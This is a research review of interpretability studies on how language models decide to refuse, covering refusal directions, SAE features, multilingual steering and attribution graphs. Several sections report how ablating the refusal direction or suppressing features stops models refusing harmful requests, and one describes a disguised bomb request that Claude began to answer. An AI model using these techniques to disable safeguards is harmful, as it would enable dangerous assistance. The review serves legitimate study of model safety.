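How researchers remove a direction can affect the result even within one model. Reblitz-Richardson subtracted the refusal direction from the output of a single layer in OLMo-3 without changing the weights, and the model's decision changed on 50 of 100 harmful requests. The model began to refuse 33 of them and stopped refusing 17. Five random directions changed no decisions. The refusal direction clearly affected decisions at that layer, but removing it there did not eliminate refusal.

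The clearest exception to the 2024 finding is GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Reblitz-Richardson tried three directions. The direction from the end of the prompt reversed only 4 per cent of refusals on new requests while keeping the text coherent. The one from the last token of the reasoning reversed none, and the one averaged over the reasoning stopped refusals mostly by making the output incoherent.

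Three failures don't prove that no direction would work, and the experiment didn't include an optimised search like Wollschläger and colleagues'. But the result makes sense for a model that can change its decision while it reasons. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted into the model's reasoning an argument that a harmless request was dangerous, the model refused in all seven cases. The 2024 method looks for a direction at the end of the prompt, but the model's decision could evidently still change after that point.

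### Does refusal begin before chat training?

Some language models can refuse harmful requests before chat training. Researchers used to assume that models learn to refuse during that training, because a base model has only learned to continue text. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. The base models refused 48 per cent on average, against 90 per cent for their chat versions. Both groups refused 3 per cent of harmless requests, so the base models were not simply refusing everything.

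Kissane and colleagues also computed refusal directions from the base and chat versions of each model and used them to edit the base model. In Qwen and Gemma, adding either version's direction increased refusals, and ablating it almost eliminated them. Kissane and colleagues infer that chat training strengthens a mechanism these base models already have.

A less surprising explanation is that the pretraining text of Qwen and Gemma 2, which came out after ChatGPT, may include ChatGPT's refusals. Readers of the post also pointed out that the developers of Qwen2, the next version, had deliberately put instruction data into pretraining. LLaMA 1 is the better test because its data predate ChatGPT. It refused about half of the harmful requests, but often bluntly or by claiming not to understand. Adding a refusal direction made it refuse more, but ablation did not work. Chat training seems to have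 changed the mechanism more in LLaMA 1 than in the other two models, though LLaMA 1 is also less capable.

Reblitz-Richardson reached a different conclusion about OLMo-3. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in the base model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the refusal direction in the final chat model. That is above chance, since 95 per cent of random directions with a realistic spread scored below 0.070. Noise can't explain the low similarity, because each direction came out nearly the same when computed from different halves of the prompts. Over 13 late checkpoints, the base model's direction settled into its final form without moving closer to the chat model's. Reblitz-Richardson therefore describes the refusal direction as mostly new, with a weak precursor.

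These findings are compatible, because Kissane and colleagues measured behaviour and the effects of edits, while Reblitz-Richardson measured an angle. A model could refuse before chat training and then acquire a new internal representation for refusing, as LLaMA 1 may have done. Steering along one direction can also move the activation along another, even when the two are far from parallel. At a cosine similarity of 0.155, adding 10 units along the first direction moves the activation 1.55 units along the second, and researchers can add more than 10.

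A weak precursor doesn't easily explain the ablation results in Qwen and Gemma, because removing one direction would leave most of the other in place. But these results and the low similarity come from different models, so the simplest reading is that models differ in how much of the mechanism they inherit. The low similarity may also be partly due to where Reblitz-Richardson measured it, at a chat-format marker that may have been rare in the base model's training data.

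A second study of OLMo-3 7B helps connect the two. In *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, Maruyama, Pace and colleagues computed directions for seven kinds of harm at 39 points in training, then used directions from several of these points to steer the final chat model. Directions from early pretraining were useless or made the output incoherent, those from late pretraining changed the refusal rate modestly, and those from after chat training began had much larger effects. The largest single change in the directions came with supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of chat training.

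OLMo-3 has a usable representation of harm before chat training, and chat training makes refusal much more sensitive to harm. Maruyama, Pace and colleagues also found that adding a harm direction could raise the refusal rate to nearly 100 per cent, while subtracting it lowered the rate only slightly. They take this to mean that harm is only one of the inputs to refusal.

### Refusal across languages

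A single refusal direction can work across languages. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, computed a refusal direction from English prompts and ablated it while the model responded to harmful requests in other languages. They repeated the experiment with directions from German, Chinese and Thai, using a set of prompts in 14 languages for both experiments. Refusals collapsed in almost every case, and the directions from different languages were roughly parallel.

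The directions all came from languages in which the model already refused reliably. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5 14B. The unedited model refused about 95 per cent of harmful requests in English, 75 per cent in Belarusian, 12 per cent in Bashkir and 8 per cent in Tajik.

The Belarusian direction was close to the English one and worked almost as well in most of the languages. The Bashkir and Tajik directions were not close to the English one. Ablating the Tajik direction left the Tajik refusal rate unchanged, and ablating the Bashkir direction raised the Bashkir rate from 12 to about 28 per cent. However, the Tajik direction removed more than half of the refusals in Belarusian, so Ivanova's conclusion that directions from languages like Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably control refusal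 in any language is slightly too strong.

The method may explain the failures. If a model rarely refuses in Bashkir, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless Bashkir requests will contain little related to refusal. The model also separated the two groups poorly in Bashkir, scoring 0.05 compared with 0.36 in English, on a scale where 0 means overlapping clusters and 1 means perfectly distinct ones.

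The model can still refuse in these languages, since adding the English direction raised the refusal rate from 12 to 59 per cent in Bashkir and from 8 to 57 per cent in Tajik. This suggests that all four languages share much of the mechanism that turns the direction into a refusal, and that the model often fails to activate the direction when it reads Bashkir or Tajik.

### What remains of the 2024 claim

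The finding that editing one direction can be enough to change whether a model refuses has held up in many chat models. A direction found in English also works in many other languages. GPT-OSS is an exception, and the result can depend on where and how researchers make the edit.

"Mediated by a single direction" is much less accurate as a description of how models decide whether to refuse. Models represent harm separately from refusal, refusals for different reasons overlap only partly, and optimisation finds other directions that affect whether the model refuses. Even in OLMo-3, where ablating one direction does remove refusal, many components help to write that direction. The attention head that contributes most accounts for about 12 per cent of the heads' total contribution, and it takes 67 heads to reach 80 per cent. Changing one direction can therefore be enough to change the behaviour,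 even though that direction is only part of the mechanism that produces it.

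## Refusal broken down into SAE features

An SAE can rewrite the refusal direction as a weighted sum of features, a breakdown that a difference-in-means does not provide. If a few interpretable features make up most of the sum, researchers can learn what the model responds to when it refuses.

### The SAE's training data

Whether refusal can be broken down into SAE features depends on the SAE's training text. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, with the same settings and 32,768 features each. One learned from 400 million tokens of web text and the other from 400 million tokens of chatbot conversations.

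The two SAEs scored similarly on the usual measures. On chat text, the chat-trained SAE explained 81 per cent of the variance in the activations and the web-trained one explained 75 per cent. They differed much more in how well they reconstructed the refusal direction. Kissane and colleagues needed more than 32 features from the web-trained SAE to approximate the direction better than one feature from the chat-trained SAE did.

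That feature was active on chat-format markers at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refused. Ablating its direction reduced refusals slightly more than ablating the refusal direction. The features with the largest weights in the web-trained SAE were harder to connect with refusal. One was often active at the end of the assistant's replies, and another on line breaks in text about chemistry. The web-trained feature closest to the refusal direction seemed to respond to any mention of harm, such as the word "bomb".

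Kissane and colleagues suggest that web text contains plenty of harmful content but few harmful requests to an assistant, so a feature for such requests would be of little use to an SAE. The largest SAE trained on Claude lacked features for many London boroughs for the same reason. The training text mattered more than the choice of model for reconstructing the refusal direction. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat text did better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text.

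The study covers one very small model and one SAE per dataset, so some of the difference could be due to chance in training. Still, when a refusal direction looks scattered across dozens of features, the scatter may come more from the SAE's dictionary than from the model. This affects later work because several of the public SAEs used to study refusal were trained on base models.

### Features that feed the direction

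An SAE can also help explain how a model produces the refusal direction. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) looked for features in an early layer of Gemma 2 2B that would strengthen the direction in a later layer. They calculated the gradient of the refusal signal, which measures how much the signal changes with a small change in each entry of the earlier activation. They then scored each feature by the dot product of its direction with this gradient.

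Suppose the refusal signal equals 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the two entries of the earlier activation. The gradient is then (2, −1). A feature with the direction (1, 0) scores 2, so raising it would strengthen the signal, while a feature with the direction (0, 1) scores −1, so raising it would weaken the signal.

Lee, Breck and Arditi tried this on three harmless prompts that they wrote to be near the border of what the model refuses. The prompts asked for a strategy for hugging a person, a way to test the effect of a new bacterium in a laboratory, and a way to get a client to pay for a service. The model answered all three. For the hugging prompt, the highest-scoring features had labels about sexual content, sexual violence and domination, while the lowest-scoring ones had labels about social gestures, farewells and greetings.

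Raising a high-scoring feature on the prompt's tokens made the model refuse, and the refusal usually matched the feature's topic. For example, raising a feature for infectious diseases made the model decline to help with the experiment because it might involve a "potentially dangerous pathogen".

The score depends on a feature's direction but not on whether the feature is active on the prompt, so it finds features that could trigger a refusal, which may not be the ones that normally do. The wording of the refusals is also weak evidence because, as a reader of the post pointed out, a model may commit to refusing before writing a justification. Adding the refusal direction itself also produced reasons that suited the prompt, such as the danger of working with bacteria. The experiment does show that quite specific concepts can contribute to a general refusal signal, at least on three hand-written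 prompts.

### The cost of raising refusal features

Researchers can also use refusal features to make a model more cautious. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) controlled refusal in the small model Phi-3 Mini through a few SAE features. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* that O'Brien's team held the features at raised values while the model ran, and warned that this could lower its overall performance.

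Ablating the refusal direction reduced general ability only slightly in the 2024 experiment. The difference is likely because ablation removes only the component an activation already has along the direction, while holding a feature at a high value adds its direction to activations even on text unrelated to refusal.

Removing a feature may not stop refusal, even if raising it causes refusal. Prakash and colleagues adapted the first step of this selection method to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Ablating the features it found stopped at most about a tenth of refusals in either model. This was not a full replication, because they left out the later step, which tests candidates by raising them.

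### From harm features to refusal features

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for a small set of features that accounts for a refusal in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They combined two ways of choosing features.

One was closeness to the refusal direction. The other was attribution, a fast approximation to activation patching. Patching thousands of features one at a time would take too long, so attribution estimates each feature's effect from a gradient:

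$$\text{effect}_i \approx (z_i' - z_i)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the feature's strength when the model refuses, and $z_i'$ is its strength in a comparison run in which the model answers. The metric *m* measures how strongly the model favours the first word of an answer over the first word of a refusal. If a feature falls from 4 to 1, and each unit lowers *m* by 0.1, its estimated effect on *m* is −3 × −0.1 = 0.3.

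Neither criterion was reliable alone. Attribution did poorly because it is based only on the next word, while a refusal is many words long. Closeness to the refusal direction worked in Llama but not in Gemma. Yeo and colleagues therefore shortlisted the features closest to the refusal direction in every layer, ranked them by attribution and kept the top 20 for each request. Suppressing these 20 was effective at stopping refusals in both models.

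The main weakness of this result is that Yeo and colleagues chose the features using the same requests they tested them on. The result shows that a small set of influential features exists for a given request, but not that a set chosen in advance would work on new requests. They accepted this limitation because they wanted to compare ways of selecting features.

To find out what the features do, Yeo and colleagues repeated the selection for seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama were selected for every category. They called these refusal features, and called the rest, which were selected for only some categories, harm features. Suppressing the refusal features stopped many more refusals than suppressing the harm features did, even in the category the harm features were selected for.

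They then suppressed the harm features and measured the refusal features at the end of the prompt. The strength of the refusal features fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% when they suppressed random features. The probability that the reply would begin with "I", as in "I cannot help", fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for random features.

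These results support the view that features for particular harms activate general refusal features, which then produce the refusal. This also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions.

However, the design may exaggerate the link. Yeo and colleagues picked the harm features partly because their directions resemble the refusal direction. Subtracting such a feature removes some of the refusal signal directly, which also weakens later features that respond to that signal, even if the model does not normally rely on the connection. The comparison with random features does not rule this out, because those features were not similarly close to the refusal direction. Most of the random features would also have been inactive on any given token, although Yeo and colleagues partly compensated by using sets 100 times as large.

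The suppression also went further than switching the features off, setting them to values that SAE features never take on their own. The figures therefore show how strongly harm features can affect refusal features, which may be more than they do in normal use. The names are also not proof of what the features represent, because a feature for harmful requests in general would appear in all seven categories and be counted as a refusal feature.

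### What a probe on refusal features detects

Yeo and colleagues also studied harmful requests disguised to seem harmless. They took disguised requests that the models answered and compared them with plain versions that the models refused. The refusal features were 73 per cent weaker on the disguised version in Gemma and 40 per cent weaker in Llama. The harm features were 49 per cent weaker in Gemma but only 10 per cent weaker in Llama. Llama therefore seems to have kept most of its representation of the harm while its refusal features responded much less.

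Finally, they trained two probes to separate plain harmful requests from harmless ones. One used only the refusal features, and the other used the whole activation. They tested both on a mix of plain harmful requests and disguised ones that the model had answered.

| Model and probe | Plain requests | Disguised requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, refusal features | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
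| Gemma, whole activation | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Llama, refusal features | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Llama, whole activation | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.51 |

The averages are easy to misread because Yeo and colleagues scored a probe as right about a disguised request if it classified the request as *harmless*, as the model had. The score of 0.03 for Llama's ordinary probe therefore means it classified 97 per cent of the disguised requests as harmful, while the probe on refusal features classified only 34 per cent that way.

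The refusal features are better for predicting what the model will do, but worse for detecting harm. The ordinary probe would be better for catching disguised requests in both models. The test partly answers the objection about reusing evaluation data, since the refusal features came from a different dataset and still tracked the models' behaviour.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

If particular concepts feed general refusal features, different kinds of refusal should overlap without being identical. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Some concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others involved incomplete requests, requests beyond the model's abilities, questions that treated the model as a person, and harmless requests refused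 by mistake.

A difference-in-means direction was computed for each kind of refusal. In Gemma, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled the directions for incomplete or impossible requests.

A cosine similarity of about 0.5 is weaker evidence of a common component than it seems, because sharing a comparison group can produce that much similarity by itself. Joad and colleagues computed most of the directions by subtracting the same average, taken from one pool of harmless prompts. If two other averages are as far from the harmless average as they are from each other, the three form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions that start at the harmless average have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5.

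Adding the directions gave better evidence that they share something. Joad and colleagues used a test set on which each unedited model refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. Adding any of the eleven directions made Gemma refuse at least 92 per cent of each kind. The other models behaved similarly in most cases, but adding the direction for incomplete requests barely changed Qwen's refusal rates. Rates close to 100 per cent could hide differences between the directions, although the researchers report a similar pattern for weaker edits.

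The effects of removing the directions varied much more. In Gemma, ablating the direction for one kind of refusal stopped at most 14 per cent of refusals on a shared set of harmful prompts. In Qwen, the figure ranged from 1 to 74 per cent, depending on the direction. This would be expected if each direction overlaps with the model's refusal signal enough to trigger it, but not always enough for ablation to erase it.

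Joad and colleagues then used SAEs to look for what the directions share. For each kind of refusal, they selected features that were active more often before correct refusals than before answers to harmless prompts. A small core of features recurred across the eleven kinds, and a long tail of others appeared in only one or a few. The core features had labels such as prohibited content and disinformation. The tail included features associated with short "I don't understand" replies and legal disclaimers.

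Adding a combination of the top features for any kind of refusal again made the models refuse both harmful and harmless prompts, while random features had much weaker effects. The style of the refusal, however, changed with the direction. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person made it stress that it is not human, and the direction for incomplete requests made it express confusion. Joad and colleagues infer that the shared core controls whether the model refuses and the tail shapes how.

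This would explain why directions that are far from parallel can have nearly the same effect. Adding the core and the tail separately would test this explanation more directly. The core may also be less uniform than it looks, because some shared features have labels about harm in one dataset and about the model's abilities in another.

### Features that become active after an edit

A feature can matter to refusal even if it becomes active only after researchers ablate other features. Prakash and colleagues searched for features whose combined ablation stops refusal and discarded those that made little difference. Across 861 harmful prompts, this left 110 features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen active features had almost no effect.

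77 of the Llama features and 1,656 of the Gemma features were inactive on the prompts for which the search had selected them. Ablating an inactive feature should change nothing, but when Prakash and colleagues left these features out of the ablation, both models again refused many of the prompts. The researchers attribute this to the hydra effect, in which inactive features become active once others are ablated.

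Where the dormant features became active is a reason for caution. In Llama, 74 per cent of them became active on fixed tokens of the chat format, and nearly all of those on the token that marks the beginning of the text. In these models, the activation at a token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the activation at the beginning of the text cannot contain information about the request. Features that become active there must be responding to the edit. Yeo and colleagues excluded this token from their analysis, partly because it comes before the harmful request.

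The evidence from Gemma is better. Its dormant features became active on a wider range of tokens, and raising their activations made the model describe meditation as potentially harmful. The features therefore seem to have some connection with refusal, though this does not show that they normally serve as a backup.

Many of the features that mattered to refusal had no obvious connection with it. In both models, most had labels about programming or punctuation. Prakash and colleagues asked three people to match Llama's features to types of harm, using each feature's label and strongest examples. Their answers agreed with the features' activity only 13 per cent of the time. A feature can evidently affect refusal without having a clear meaning, or at least without a label that captures it.

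### Reasons for refusing and opening words

Two studies from November 2026 examined the wording of refusals. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) compared two kinds of prompts that Gemma 2 9B declined, harmful requests and questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt is. They trained one classifier to separate each kind from neutral questions, and the two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.25.

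Ablating SAE features associated with harmful requests cut refusals of those requests from 100 to 55 per cent, while the model still refused every question about itself. When features associated with questions about the model were ablated instead, refusals of those questions fell from 100 to 35 per cent and refusals of harmful requests fell only to 95 per cent. Ablating random features had no effect. These percentages come from small sets of prompts, and the model often evaded the questions about itself instead of answering them.

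Khindkar and Povarova then took the difference-in-means between harmful and neutral prompts and added it while the model responded to ten questions about itself. The model generally still declined but gave different reasons. Expressions such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions produced at most 2.16. Part of the increase reflects more formulaic refusals, because the list of expressions included "I cannot provide". The reverse edit had a much smaller effect.

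Khindkar and Povarova describe the 2024 refusal direction as a mixture of components for different categories. Their experiments support the existence of such components, but less clearly show that the 2024 direction contains both of them. They computed their version of the 2024 direction from harmful and neutral prompts alone, and its cosine similarity with the direction for questions about the model was only 0.24.

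*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studied factual questions that Qwen3 1.7B either declined to answer or got wrong. Nearly all of the refusals began with "As of my knowledge cutoff". Several features of an SAE at the last layer were more active before refusals than before wrong answers. These features seemed to represent hedging, official language, politeness, apology and the opening word "As".

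In a sample of 30 questions that the model had originally answered wrongly, adding the opening-word feature's direction made a refusal opening the most likely start to every reply. The apology feature was active before 97 per cent of refusals, but adding its direction never made the model begin with an apology. Kazei concludes that the opening-word feature has the causal effect, while the evidence for the neighbouring features is only correlational.

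When Kazei used various directions to make the model's replies begin like refusals, only about a third ended as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Starting the reply with the same words, without editing any activations, produced about the same share of refusals.

That similarity is partly due to Kazei making the edits after the last layer. At that point the model only converts the activation into logits, and it can't use the edited activation directly when computing later tokens. The edits could therefore affect the rest of the reply only through its first word. A feature that normally influences tone or content in some other way would have appeared to have no effect.

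The two studies are therefore compatible. Khindkar and Povarova edited a middle layer, so later layers could turn the change into different reasons for refusing. Kazei edited the last layer, where an edit could change little except the next word. The studies also covered different models and kinds of refusal, and Kazei did not test whether the opening-word feature contributes to refusing harmful requests.

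### Where the accounts agree

The studies disagree about how many features refusal involves. Kissane and colleagues matched the refusal direction in a small model with a single feature, while Prakash and colleagues collected thousands of features in Gemma across many prompts. These counts depend on the SAE, the selection method and the number of prompts, so they do not measure how many parts the model's refusal mechanism has.

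The studies agree much more about the roles features play. Features for the content of a request can strengthen a more general refusal signal, and the wording of a refusal can change while the decision stays the same. The feature labels in Gemma 2 9B fit this progression from request content to refusal wording. Khindkar and Povarova found that the features most associated with harmful requests concerned instructions and chemical reactions in an early layer, and apologies and safety warnings in a late one.

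Different features and directions can also have nearly the same effect on behaviour. The opening-word feature in Qwen3 was almost perpendicular to the direction Kazei found with a probe, yet both produced the same openings. This agrees with the results for the eleven kinds of refusal and with the cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found. A direction or SAE feature that controls refusal is therefore not necessarily one the model itself uses.

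## Tracing computations from feature to feature

Yeo and colleagues tested a connection between features by suppressing harm features, and saw refusal features weaken. Explaining a model's answer requires tracing a circuit of such connections from the prompt to the output.

### Circuits of SAE features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream at every layer. One of their tasks was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb should be "does" rather than "do", even though the nearest noun is plural. They paired each prompt with one that differed only in the number of the subject, and measured how strongly the model preferred one verb form over the other.

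Marks and colleagues estimated each feature's effect from gradients, as Yeo and colleagues later did. An estimate from a single gradient can be badly wrong where the output levels off. Suppose the output equals a feature's strength up to 1 and then stays at 1. Reducing the feature from 4 to 0 lowers the output by 1, but the gradient at 4 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. Marks and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at ten evenly spaced points between the two values. In this example, three of the ten points (0, 0.4 and 0.8) have a gradient of 1 and the rest have a gradient of zero, so the estimate is 0.3 × −4 = −1.2, much closer to the true change of −1. Averaging mattered most in the earliest layers.

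They kept the features whose estimated effects exceeded a threshold, and chose the connections between them in a similar way. They also kept the SAEs' reconstruction errors, which made up 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations, and treated each error as a node in the circuit with its own estimated effect. Nobody can interpret these error nodes, but leaving them out would degrade the model being analysed. Their effects also indicate how much of the behaviour the SAE features don't explain.

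To measure how much of the model's performance a circuit accounts for, Marks and colleagues set everything outside it to its average value and calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* is the preference for the right verb, *C* is the circuit, *M* is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with everything averaged. If *m* is 5 for the whole model, 1 for the averaged model and 3 for the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.5.

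In the SAE circuits, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. This comparison favours the SAE circuits, because one error node can carry as much information as a whole activation. Removing the residual stream's error nodes sharply reduced performance. A second test did not depend on the error nodes in this way. Even with all of them left in place, ablating a few features eliminated the model's performance, while the same result required ablating hundreds of neurons.

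The circuit they interpreted in detail had 86 nodes. Some features detected whether the subject was singular or plural, others detected the start of the clause about the managers, and others promoted the matching verb forms. This explanation is readable, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, which means it covers about a fifth of the model's performance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also points out this gap.

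### Removing an unwanted cue

Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to change what a classifier relies on. They trained the classifier on Pythia's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could do well by detecting gender.

They found a circuit of 67 features behind the classifier's decisions, read the passages that activated each one, and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. They ablated those 55 and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, a gender score of 50 means the classifier's answers were unrelated to gender, and the last column gives its lowest accuracy among the four groups.

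| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features ablated | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Ablated, then retrained on the same data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The retrained classifier was nearly as good as one trained on balanced data, though it needed no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. The researchers could not apply the same procedure to neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to choose which 55 neurons to ablate, accuracy at predicting profession reached only 75.5 per cent.

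This is good evidence that the features were useful, but a weaker test of whether the method can reveal an unknown cue, because the researchers had built the gender cue into the data.

### Transcoders

Gradients only estimate how features affect each other, and MLP layers make exact calculation difficult. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains that an SAE feature typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. A feature's effect on the layer's output therefore depends on which other features are active.

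A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the layer. It has the same form as an SAE, but its training target is the MLP's output rather than its input:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) \approx b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Each feature reads the layer's input along one direction and writes to the layer's output along another. If an early feature writes along (1, 0) and a later one reads along (0.8, 0.6), each unit of the early feature's activation adds 0.8 to the later one's input.

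Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read at one layer but write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The imitation of layer ℓ then combines features from all the layers up to it:

$$\hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,k \to \ell}\, z^{k}$$

Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter circuits than transcoders trained separately on each layer. When a model had to complete an analogy with "Denmark", the separate transcoders produced a chain of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen, each strengthening the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. But if the model does strengthen the concept step by step, the shorter circuit misrepresents how the model works.

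Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph maps the features that contributed to one output token on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows:

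1. They replace the output of each MLP layer with the transcoder's imitation. An error node at each token and layer supplies whatever the imitation misses.
2. They freeze the attention patterns, so each head keeps the attention weights it had on this prompt. They also freeze the factors by which the model rescales its activations. Every path from one feature's output to another's input is now linear.
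3. They calculate the contribution of each feature *s* to each later feature *t* as $A_{s\to t} = z_s\,w_{s\to t}$, where $z_s$ is the first feature's strength and $w_{s\to t}$ is the total weight of all the paths between them.
4. They prune the graph, keeping the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output, and group features with similar roles by hand.
5. They edit the groups in the original model and compare the results with the graph's predictions.

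Suppose a Texas feature receives input from a Dallas feature with strength 3 and weight 0.8, a "state" feature with strength 1 and weight 0.5, and an error node that contributes −0.4. Its total input is 2.4 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 2.5. The graph includes all of this input, but the error node's contribution remains unexplained.

Pruning has to consider indirect influence as well. Ameisen and colleagues take the size of each connection, ignoring its sign, and rescale the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1. A path's strength is the product of its connections, so two steps of 0.5 and 0.4 have a combined strength of 0.2. If *A* now stands for the matrix of rescaled connections, adding up paths of every length gives

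$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The default settings typically remove nine-tenths of the nodes while losing about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour.

The error nodes make up any difference between the substitute model and the original, so with them included and everything else frozen, the two give exactly the same output on that prompt. This agreement is therefore not evidence that the graph is right. The evidence has to come from the edits in step 5, mainly from their effects further along the path and especially on the output. Effects between directly connected features are weak evidence, because editing the first feature with attention frozen will almost always change the second as predicted.

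### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It could have worked out the state first or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained both a two-step route and a direct one. In the two-step route, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The direct route ran from Dallas features to the answer.

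To test the graph, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time by setting them to negative multiples of their original values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital left the Texas features largely unchanged, and the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

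Lindsey and colleagues identified a group of California features by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. In the most convincing test, they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this answer, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The later layers must be able to combine a representation of a state with the request for a capital.

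Some swaps to places other than US states needed stronger edits, perhaps because those features fit the circuit less naturally. *ADAG* (2026) notes that researchers who traced the same kind of question in Llama 3.1 8B found a very similar two-step circuit.

### How harmful requests lead to refusal

Lindsey and colleagues also traced refusals. When they asked Claude directly how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activated features for bombs and weapons. These features and the word "make" activated features for making a bomb, and then features for dangerous requests. The features for dangerous requests, together with features for a conversation between a user and an assistant, activated general features for harmful requests and refusal. These made Claude more likely to begin with "I", its usual first word when refusing.

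The researchers then looked for connections that hold across prompts. They multiplied the direction each feature writes along by the direction each later feature reads along, and weighted the result by how often the two features were active together. Without this weighting, many strong connections would link features that are never active together, and so would have no effect in practice. Features for harmful requests in general received input from many features for particular harms, and fed into refusal features in later layers.

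Yeo and colleagues reported the same progression from specific harms to general refusal in Gemma and Llama. The evidence from Lindsey and colleagues avoids one weakness of that work, because they did not select the harm features for their resemblance to a refusal direction. The refusal features also formed several groups by meaning, which they consider more consistent with a cone of directions than with a single direction.

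Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned about particular harms in pretraining, and that later training connected them to a general feature for harmful requests. This fits their finding that features for particular harms were active mostly in ordinary text, while general harmful-request features were active mostly in conversations. They also found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on pretraining text. This is weaker evidence, because a dictionary trained without conversations may miss refusal features even if the model has them, as Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues found with SAEs.

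The connection can fail when a request is disguised. One prompt spelled "bomb" with the first letters of four words and asked how to make one. Claude wrote the word, began to answer, and refused only in the next sentence. According to the graph, it had assembled the letters separately, without representing the whole word before writing it. Even after writing the word, Claude did not connect it with the request for instructions. Claude could refuse at once if the researchers activated a feature for making a bomb at that point, at ten times the strength it later reached. Activating more general bomb features never made refusal the most likely response.

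### A default of not answering

Claude also declines questions about people it doesn't recognise. Lindsey and colleagues gave it an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he played. They traced its apology to a group of "can't answer" features, which received input from features that are active in almost any conversation with a user. Declining therefore seems to be the default unless something switches it off.

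On the Michael Jordan prompt, features for known people and known answers were active and inhibited the "can't answer" features, so Claude answered "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-person and known-answer features on the Batkin prompt, Claude named a seemingly random sport. Ferrando and colleagues had found features for known and unknown names in Gemma, and these results add a mechanism by which such features can affect the answer.

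The circuit may also explain why models make up some answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. Some features for known names and answers were weakly active, and strongly suppressing them made the model decline to answer. Claude had apparently recognised Karpathy's name but could not recall a paper he had written.

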